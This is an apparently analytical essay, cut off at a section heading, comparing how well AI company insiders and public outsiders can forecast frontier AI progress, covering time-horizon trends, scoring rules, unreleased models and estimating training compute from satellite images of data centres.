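# Can Outsiders Using Public Information Forecast Frontier AI Progress as Well as Laboratory Insiders?

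## Who counts as an insider, and how forecasts are scored

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Forecasting frontier AI progress means estimating how capable frontier models will be at a future date, or when they will reach a given level. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and their staff see unreleased models, training results and plans that nobody else sees. Independent forecasters work from published test scores, company accounts, satellite images of data centres and rumour. Most governments and investors also lack inside information, so they have a practical interest in how much that information would improve their forecasts. Measuring this takes care, because the line between insiders and outsiders is blurry and it is easy to score forecasts in a way that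 doesn't show which group forecasts better.

### Insiders, outsiders and people in between

An insider is a person with access to an AI company's unpublished models, results or plans, usually an employee or executive. An outsider relies on public information. Well-connected people who also hear rumours still count as outsiders. This is a generous definition, since the rumours can be good. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that Buck talks to researchers at the frontier companies all the time. Those he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally reveal what looks like an important trade secret.

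Buck measures the value of inside access by imagining a choice between taking a job at a frontier company, where he would learn what its employees learn, and having a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know *n* months from now. The *n* at which he would find the two equally appealing roughly measures the information lead, the time between insiders learning something and outsiders being able to learn it.

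Employees have inside information about their own company, but they learn about its rivals much as outsiders do. An Anthropic engineer forecasting OpenAI's next model is therefore close to being an outsider. Companies also keep most of their own staff out of some projects. Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from a well-connected outsider's to the chief executive's.

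Former staff lose their access when they leave but keep what they know about methods and people, which becomes outdated as quickly as the field advances. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later led the *AI 2027* scenario, is a prominent forecaster in this group.

Evaluators with early access are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's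 own. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

A person on such a team may know roughly what an insider knows but cannot pass all of it on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. The evaluators could publish their broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. For forecasting purposes, the evaluators count as insiders. Their readers are still outsiders, though they have one more well-informed opinion to draw on.

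### Benchmarks and time horizons

Many forecasts about AI capabilities concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Benchmarks usually become less useful as models' scores approach the maximum. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that many frontier models have since bunched in the high 80s, where their scores barely distinguish them. Forecasting several years ahead is harder still because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains, nobody has yet built tests hard enough for the models of that time.

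Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a scale that can stretch further. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anything from one second to thirty hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted a curve for each model:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

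Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

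The logarithm of the horizon climbs roughly along a straight line when plotted against release date, which means that the horizon itself multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time elapsed, and d is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimate d at 207 days for 2019 to 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 131 days, the doubling time on METR's revised tasks since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

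The success rate matters as much as the date. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that, if horizons double every seven months, models will complete a task 80% of the time about 14 months after they can complete it half the time.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a real forecast built on the formula. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Growth at the long-run doubling time would have raised that to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought growth might have sped up and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Over twelve months, the formula gives doubling times of 7.6, 5.3 and 4.0 months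 for horizons of 15, 24 and 40 hours, so the forecast was in effect a forecast of d. By early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. It was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the increase between them covered more than half of the doublings in Cotra's median for the whole year. She wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

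It is less clear whether the year proved her wrong. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test set had few tasks that long, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's median, but they used new and harder tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), suggests that doubling times are safer to forecast than the horizons themselves. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

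### How far ahead the forecast reaches

Insiders should forecast the next release much better than outsiders, at least for their own company. The model may already be running internally, in which case insiders can look up its test scores, while outsiders have to rely on the trend and rumours.

For forecasts of scores or horizons one to three years out, the formula shows roughly how much seeing an unreleased model helps. An insider who has seen today's model knows H0 early, and a lead of L days multiplies the starting figure by 2^(L/d). With a doubling time of 131 days and Buck's guess of a two-and-a-half-month lead, the insider starts from a figure about 1.5 times as high. Insiders and outsiders both still have to guess d. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days, and over two years the horizon grows 113-fold at the fast end and 23-fold at the slow end. Seeing one model early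 does little to narrow that fivefold spread. Knowing about a new training method, or plans for a much larger training run, might narrow it a good deal, since these can change d itself. If insiders do better at this range, this kind of information is probably what helps them.

Distant milestones such as human-level AI raise other problems, partly because people mean different things by them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date it is widely deployed and the date the economy visibly changes. A researcher who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 can both be right if they mean different dates. Outsiders may not even be able to tell when a capability first exists. Nobody has a proper record of forecasting human-level AI, because it has not arrived. AI researchers know the subject, while superforecasters,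 people with exceptional scored records in earlier tournaments, know how to forecast, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for giving more weight to either kind of expertise. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, warns that habits that work well on short-term questions, such as expecting slow change, may be bad ones for long-term questions. Knowing test results a few months early seems unlikely to resolve many of these problems.

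### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a measure of accuracy. The Brier score is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is also 0, but the score falls without limit as that probability approaches 0.

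Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023). Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance but says 0% to look decisive can expect a Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 they could expect for saying 30%.

The rules part ways over surprises. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 10%, another 2% and another 0.1%.

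| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 2% | 0.96 | −3.91 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | −6.91 |

On the Brier score, all three did badly and the two lower forecasts are nearly tied. On the log score, each lower forecast does much worse than the one above it. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, explain that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities and the log score on relative ones. They advise choosing the score to suit the task. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) likewise finds no ranking of forecasters that everyone would have to accept. A regulator worried about a sudden jump in capabilities would care mostly about the difference between 2% and 0.1%, which favours the log score. However, a single miss on the log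 score can outweigh an otherwise good record.

*Hurdles of using forecasting* gives an example of how slowly such differences appear. A catastrophe with a 2% chance each year takes fifty years to arrive on average, and until it does, people who said roughly 0% have the better record. Suppose it comes in the fiftieth year. The Brier scores then add up to 0.98 for the 2% forecaster and 1.00 for someone who said exactly zero, whereas their log scores add up to −4.9 and minus infinity, respectively.

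A standard way to score a forecast of a range, such as Cotra's, is to ask "will the result be at most this much?" for every possible value, give each yes-or-no question a Brier score, and add up the scores. A narrow range around the actual result scores best.

Forecasters are calibrated if the things they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that people who reason correctly from their evidence will be calibrated however little evidence they have. Private information can therefore make forecasts much more accurate without improving calibration. If 50 of 100 planned model releases arrive on time, an outsider who gives every release a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). An insider who gives 90% to half of the releases, of which 45 arrive on time,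 and 10% to the other half, of which 5 do, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09.

### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would require insiders and outsiders to answer the same questions on the same date under the same scoring rule, with enough independent questions. Real comparisons tend to fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Forecasters can use the same term for different quantities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from public tests with those OpenAI and Google measure on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the public figures were 33 and 41 times longer. An employee tracking the internal figure and an outsider extending METR's chart could therefore give very different answers about "the time horizon" and both be right. The date of a forecast also matters, because an outsider who answers three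 months after an insider has three months' more news, which may be as much as the insider's whole lead.

Serafini and colleagues recommend putting a confidence interval around the difference between two forecasters' scores and naming no winner if the interval includes zero. Detecting a small advantage this way takes many questions. If an insider rightly says 60% on every question and an outsider says 50%, the insider's Brier score is better by 0.01 per question on average, but chance moves the difference on each question by about 0.1. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after nearly 400 independent questions. If the insider can rightly say 90% while the outsider still says 50%, nine questions are enough.

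*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that adding log scores across questions gives the log of the probability of the whole set of outcomes only if the events are statistically independent. AI questions are far from independent. Results on a mathematics exam, a coding benchmark and METR's tasks all come from the same few companies' models, which are built with similar chips and methods. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' successes across tasks had an average correlation of about 0.73. They also found that errors in the horizon estimates run in the same direction for all models, because an easy task set lengthens every horizon.

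A fast year affects the answers to all fifty questions at once, so a forecaster wins or loses on all of them depending on one guess about the pace of progress. If the errors on any two questions had a correlation of 0.5 (a figure picked for illustration), the fifty together would provide about as much evidence as two independent questions. Adding ten more benchmarks in the same year would barely change that. Repeating the same few questions each year, through fast years and slow ones, would help much more.

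## What company staff know first, and how long it stays private

Company staff learn about unreleased models, training methods, safety findings and release plans before anyone else, and these stay private for different lengths of time. A new model's test scores usually come out within weeks or months. A training method can stay secret for longer, and a failed experiment may never become public.

### Unreleased models

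Most frontier models exist inside their companies before the public can use them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their makers appear to have used internally before release. It adds that a company can also keep a model internal permanently. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work in the company, such as AI research, generating training data or running evaluations. Staff can learn how well a model awaiting release performs a little earlier than outsiders can. If the model is already doing AI research, it could also speed up AI progress.

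Even within a company, people get access to a new model in stages. Those training it see early results during training. Early results from Claude Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff at large use it. A few outsiders also get early access. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, told 80,000 Hours about working in 2022 for OpenAI's red team, which probes models for dangerous behaviour. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release, and to Anthropic's scores for it on 212 benchmarks.

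The best-known long delay between training and release is GPT-4's. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before releasing the model in March 2023. For those seven months, staff knew that the next model was smarter than outsiders had reason to expect. Most of the delay was deliberate. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement.

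In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, the model that was better at mathematics was still months from release. Outsiders knew the Olympiad result but could not try the model on anything else, so they had no good way to tell whether OpenAI had made progress on mathematics alone or on reasoning in general.

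Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's risk report from that month covered nothing stronger than Opus 4.6. On 7 April, six weeks after staff got the model, Anthropic published its system card, a long document on a model's test results and risks. It offered the model only to partner organisations that maintain important software, because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security holes in major operating systems and browsers. The public first got a model of the same class on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff did. That model, Claude Fable 5, is a successor with safeguards that block high-risk uses (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

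The information lead probably shrank by less than the drop from seven months for GPT-4 to six weeks for Mythos. GPT-4's seven months start at the end of pretraining, while Mythos's six weeks start when staff at large could use the model, after at least some of the later training. Mythos's delay would be longer if it were also counted from the end of pretraining, as Buck counts GPT-4's.

### Training methods

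The people working on a method know about it first, and others in the same company may hear little. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it to work through a long chain of thought before answering. An earlier version of the project, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, and Buck and Anders get their figure of ten months from the gap between that date and o1's release. But Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company had by then worked on reasoning for years, and that the approach later spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months.

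Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about the method. If so, its staff had important private information and did not realise how private it was. Knowing about Q* might have made an OpenAI employee worse at forecasting what Google or Anthropic would release in early 2024, because the employee would have assumed that those companies had the method too.

Scaling results are another of Buck's examples. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more training text. Most large models then were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, so companies could get better models without buying more chips. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before DeepMind published it, though Buck doesn't say how long before, and he thinks it would have helped outsiders predict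 progress. He also believes OpenAI staff learned well before others that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. Without that result, an outsider who had forecast rapid gains from such training would have kept forecasting them. Results like that may stay private the longest, since a company has little reason to announce a disappointment.

It is hard to tell how many such secrets remain. Buck thinks there are few, mainly because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the closed ones despite less compute and worse data. The size of that gap depends on the tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of eight to ten months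 on private benchmarks, whose questions are harder to train on.

Neither figure measures secrecy directly. Developers of open-weight models probably train them partly on the outputs of closed models, a practice called distillation, which lets them copy a method's results without knowing the method. Buck concedes that the gap in methods is therefore wider than the gap in scores.

Anthropic published Mythos's scores but kept the method behind them private. It attributed the model's unusually large gains to human research and interviewed the people involved to check. *Excerpts and notes on mythos model card* records that Anthropic called this the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the details were research-sensitive. An outsider who read the card in April learned that something had worked very well, but not whether it would work again on the next model.

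### Safety findings

Safety findings cover how a model misbehaves, how the company trains it not to, and what would stop a release. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings on each model, collect comments from colleagues and send the results to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final judgement. Buck thinks employees have their largest information advantage over outsiders in this area. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Companies have published very little about it. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views on the risk from misaligned models because of what they learned inside, while others told him that the private information made little difference.

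For forecasting, safety findings matter mostly because they can delay a release, as the cyber tests did with Mythos Preview, or because they include measurements of capability. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included such a measurement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its own research "significantly faster", though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. An outsider could have read the public wording as 1.2 or as 1.9, which would lead to quite different forecasts.

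METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this risk.

### Plans and release dates

Plans are usually clearest to executives and to the teams carrying them out. For example, McGrew says that while OpenAI was training o1, its researchers already knew they wanted a reasoning model that could use tools in the middle of its chain of thought. This was hard to do, and it took them six months to build and release it, in o3. An outsider might have guessed that tool use would come next, since McGrew calls it pretty obvious, but could not have known that a team was working on it or how the work was going.

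Companies also make private forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic showed METR predictions of a future model's results in the autumn of 2026. Plans are less certain than test scores because training runs fail and safety tests turn up problems. Release dates are the part of a plan that outsiders can most easily bet on, but they are the least useful part for forecasting capabilities several years out.

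Many forecasts of frontier progress concern the best result by any company, so an employee who knows one company's results knows only the minimum. Someone at Anthropic who has seen a model with a 30-hour time horizon knows that the frontier is at least 30 hours, but would have to rely on rumour to learn whether OpenAI has a model with a 60-hour horizon. Buck, though, often gets great gossip about one company from friends at another.

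### The 2.5-month estimate

Buck answers his own crystal-ball question with a median guess of 2.5 months, though he isn't very sure of it. He reaches it by considering how much more an employee knows than he does about safety work, model capabilities and training methods. He ranks safety work first and methods last, but doesn't calculate the 2.5 months from these comparisons. Company staff he asked gave a similar median. He would like someone to run a proper survey.

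Staff may be well placed to answer this because they know what is secret. But they can misjudge what other people know, as OpenAI apparently did with reasoning.

Buck's estimate is awkward to use in forecasting because he asked what information would help him make AI go well, and so gave safety work the most weight. Someone who only wanted to predict benchmark scores would care much less about character training and more about results like Chinchilla. Buck also doubts that staff now learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because companies release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them. A forecaster's estimate could be higher or lower than 2.5.

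Buck is also a well-connected outsider, so he already hears a good deal of rumour. A civil servant or pension fund manager who reads only what companies publish would gain more from the same job. Buck leaves out the other benefits of working there, such as using the newest models for research. An employee can also run an experiment to settle a question.

The crystal ball and the job would also give Buck different information. With the crystal ball, he would see the next 2.5 months of news from every company, including rivals' releases. In the job, he would learn one company's secrets in depth, including some that would never become news, but very little about the other companies. His judgment that the two are equally valuable therefore does not mean that employees can see 2.5 months ahead.

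### What a lead does to a forecast

Taking the 2.5 months literally still gives a sense of scale. If insiders have a lead of *L*, an outsider's starting figure is too low by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. The table shows this factor for the leads above. It uses METR's doubling times of 196 days over the long run and 131 days since 2023, and the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

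| Lead | 196 days | 131 days | 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks (test results of Mythos Preview) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 months (Buck's estimate) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 15 weeks (general release of a Mythos-class model) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Seven months (GPT-4) | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Ten months (the method behind o1) | 2.9 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

The same delay leaves outsiders further behind when progress is faster. At the long-run pace, GPT-4's seven-month delay put them behind by a factor of about two. If a company kept a model private for seven months at the late-2026 pace, outsiders would be behind by a factor of almost four.

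These factors overstate the disadvantage of a careful outsider, who knows that companies have unreleased models and can adjust for them. If the usual lead is 2.5 months and the usual doubling time is 3.6 months, the outsider can multiply the best public horizon by 1.6 to estimate, correctly on average, what insiders see. The outsider still doesn't know how far the unreleased model lies above or below the trend.

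When Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, Opus 4.6 was a few weeks from release. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's five hours to about 7.5 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out. METR estimated 12 hours, 1.6 times as long. An Anthropic employee who had that number in January would have known something outsiders could not have worked out by allowing for the usual lead.

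The inside number might not have helped with Cotra's question, which was about the end of the year. If the horizon had grown from 12 hours in early February at the same doubling time, it would have reached about 55 hours by 20 November, roughly twice the top figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported then on their harder tasks. Cotra's median of 24 hours, made without the inside number, looks closer. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, so part of the jump may have been measurement error. The systematic errors that ErnestScribbler considered could also shift a horizon by more than the factor of 1.6 that corresponds to Buck's lead.

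Mythos Preview was a bigger surprise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the model's score on Epoch's index that the time horizon doubled 2.86 times in the two months after Opus 4.6's release, which would take it from 12 hours to 87. The trend since 2023 would have given less than half a doubling, so an outsider's forecast based on it would have been too low by a factor of about five. The 87 hours was converted from another scale and was probably too high, given that METR reported 27 hours for public models more than seven months later. But even with half as many doublings, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about two. For six weeks, only Anthropic's staff could have known about this jump.

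When the question is about dates, an outsider who is 2.5 months behind on the current level will put every future milestone about 2.5 months too late, whatever the doubling time. But insiders and outsiders are both uncertain about the doubling time. A sixteenfold increase in the time horizon takes four doublings, or 428 days at the fast end of METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 and 644 at the slow end. That spread of about seven months is nearly three times Buck's lead.

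### When staff were surprised too

People who have early access to a model don't necessarily understand it. ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone in November 2022, including the people who built it. They knew what the model could do, as did others who had used similar chatbots, but they did not foresee how the public would react. They could not have learned this from unpublished test results, so outsiders could have forecast it about as well as insiders.

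DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was much better than most people expected. Buck says it also surprised employees of the American AI companies. They were outsiders to DeepSeek's work, and may even have been at a disadvantage if confidence in their own secrets made them pay less attention to what others were doing.

Some of Anthropic's staff initially overestimated their own model, Mythos Preview. *Excerpts and notes on mythos model card* says that in the first weeks of internal use, employees reported that the model had independently made major contributions to research, but the claims did not hold up when colleagues looked more closely. Anthropic's system card says that the company also discovered oversights late in testing that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. It adds that the company's judgements of capabilities rest increasingly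 on subjective impressions, as models reach the top of the tests that are easy to score.

In early March 2026, an insider might therefore have overestimated how much Mythos would speed up AI research. Staff could make a better estimate only as they checked the early reports, so they used part of their nominal six-week lead to find out what the model could do.

### Will the lead shrink or grow?

Buck expects the lead to shrink at first. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because nobody else was close, and he doubts that it could do so again. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewees mention other reasons capabilities become public: the need to earn money from them, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

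Those pressures weaken if one company gets well ahead, for instance because its models speed up its own research. It could then delay releases. Acharya and Delaney argue in AI Frontiers that the only company with a model able to accelerate research would have a strong reason to guard it. Of the 20 researchers interviewed who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, but the interviewees know the field well. One described how a company could satisfy the pressures both to release and to guard its work by training a large model, never releasing it, and selling cheaper models distilled from it. Customers would get steady improvements, but outsiders tracking those improvements would see a weaker version of what the company had.

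Events in 2026 fit parts of both arguments. Anthropic had a model well above trend and withheld it from the public, but it did so for fear of cyberattacks and published detailed results within six weeks. When it did release a model of that class, Fable 5, it added a restriction that partly fits the second argument. Classifiers detect attempts to use Fable 5 for building frontier AI systems and hand those requests to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic says it worries about accelerating other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. Whatever the motive, an outsider testing Fable 5 on that kind of work sees less than its full ability.

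The clearest sign that unreleased models now affect forecasts comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the internal models made that hard to argue and raised the estimated speed-up in progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. If the acceleration is real, though, Anthropic's staff had early evidence about *d* itself, which matters far more than one model's score for a forecast several years out.

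Competition also pushes companies to release a good model before a rival does, but to hide how they made it. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Buck expects companies to sell more finished tools, such as research assistants and coding agents, in which users cannot easily see what the underlying model is doing. Rules that make companies report on their internal models may reduce this secrecy, to the extent that the reports reach the public.

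Even if competition holds the delay at 2.5 months, outsiders fall further behind whenever progress speeds up, because the gap in capabilities depends on the delay divided by the doubling time (*L*/*d*). If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a 2.5-month delay would leave outsiders behind by a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.6. To keep the gap the same, companies would have to halve the delay to between five and six weeks. Mythos's test results took six weeks to become public. Safety testing accounts for some of that time, so companies could not keep cutting the delay without testing less.

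## Estimating computing power and spending from public traces

A company can keep a finished model private for months, but the data centres where it trains its models take a year or two to build and are visible in satellite images. They also need permits, electricity, chips and a great deal of money, all of which leave records. Outsiders use this evidence to estimate how much computing power a company has and how much of it could have gone into a model. They can see some data centres under construction long before anyone trains a model there.

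### The calculation

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is four numbers multiplied together:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips fall short of their peak because they have to wait for data and for one another. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each at 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations per second. Together they would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. That is a large run, but smaller than the 5 × 10^26 or so that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

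An outsider rarely knows any of the four inputs exactly. The table changes one at a time and keeps the other three as above.

| Input | Low | High | Result (× 10^26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 71,000 | 140,000 | 2.5 to 4.8 |
| Peak operations per second | 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 3.5 to 6.9 |
| Share of peak achieved | 15% | 35% | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| Days | 70 | 140 | 2.4 to 4.8 |

The range for chips allows for an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction, about what Epoch AI expects when it estimates a data centre's power. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The range for the share of peak is the one Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, so the 40% in the example was optimistic. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumes only 5% to 20%, because the model spends much of that stage generating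 answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. The range of days is just an illustration.

The estimate is 0.6 × 10^26 with all four inputs at their low ends and 12 × 10^26 with all four at their high ends, about 18 times as much. An outsider is very unlikely to get all four wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined range runs from about 1.3 to 5.8 × 10^26, a factor of just over four. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so this range still spans nearly eleven months of growth.

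The errors aren't always independent, though. A chip running a job at 4 × 10^14 operations per second achieves 40% of a 16-bit peak of 10^15, but only 20% of an 8-bit peak of 2 × 10^15. Someone who multiplies the 8-bit peak by 40% will double the estimate by mistake.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

Companies rarely publish how many chips they have, so outsiders often start by studying the data centres that house them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that its researchers learn of data centres from announcements, news and other databases, then look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation in satellite images. When they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they looked the same as an Amazon site they already knew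 in Indiana.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of these clues, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They can then estimate the IT power, the most electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

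The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Calculating capacity from the water flow in a permit for the site gives almost exactly the same figure.

In principle the method could be wrong by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with other figures, they fell between 77% and 118% of those figures, and it calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The 77–118% range makes the estimates look a little more accurate than they are, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same comparison figures. An error of a factor of 1.4 equals about two and a half months of growth in training compute, the same as Buck's guess at the information lead.

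The method can produce large errors if someone misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, and the model doesn't cover them.

Permits help with both problems. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often gives the number of generators, their capacity and the number of planned buildings. But the largest new sites increasingly have much less backup power than they need to run everything. Plans also change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. Epoch AI therefore compares as many sources as it can find. Its six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave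 between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the power. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and other equipment, so the 100,000 chips in the example would need about 145 megawatts if they were H100s. The same power would run about 70,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which can do the work of 176,000 H100s. An outsider who knows the electrical power but guesses the wrong generation of chip can therefore misestimate the computing power by a factor of nearly 1.8. To infer the generation, Epoch AI uses its databases of chip sales and owners, and assumes that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. The sales figures come from financial reports and company disclosures, as Epoch AI's *The finances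 of AI* explains.

Some outsiders have more information than others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies. Epoch AI publishes its methods and data.

### Working out what each company has

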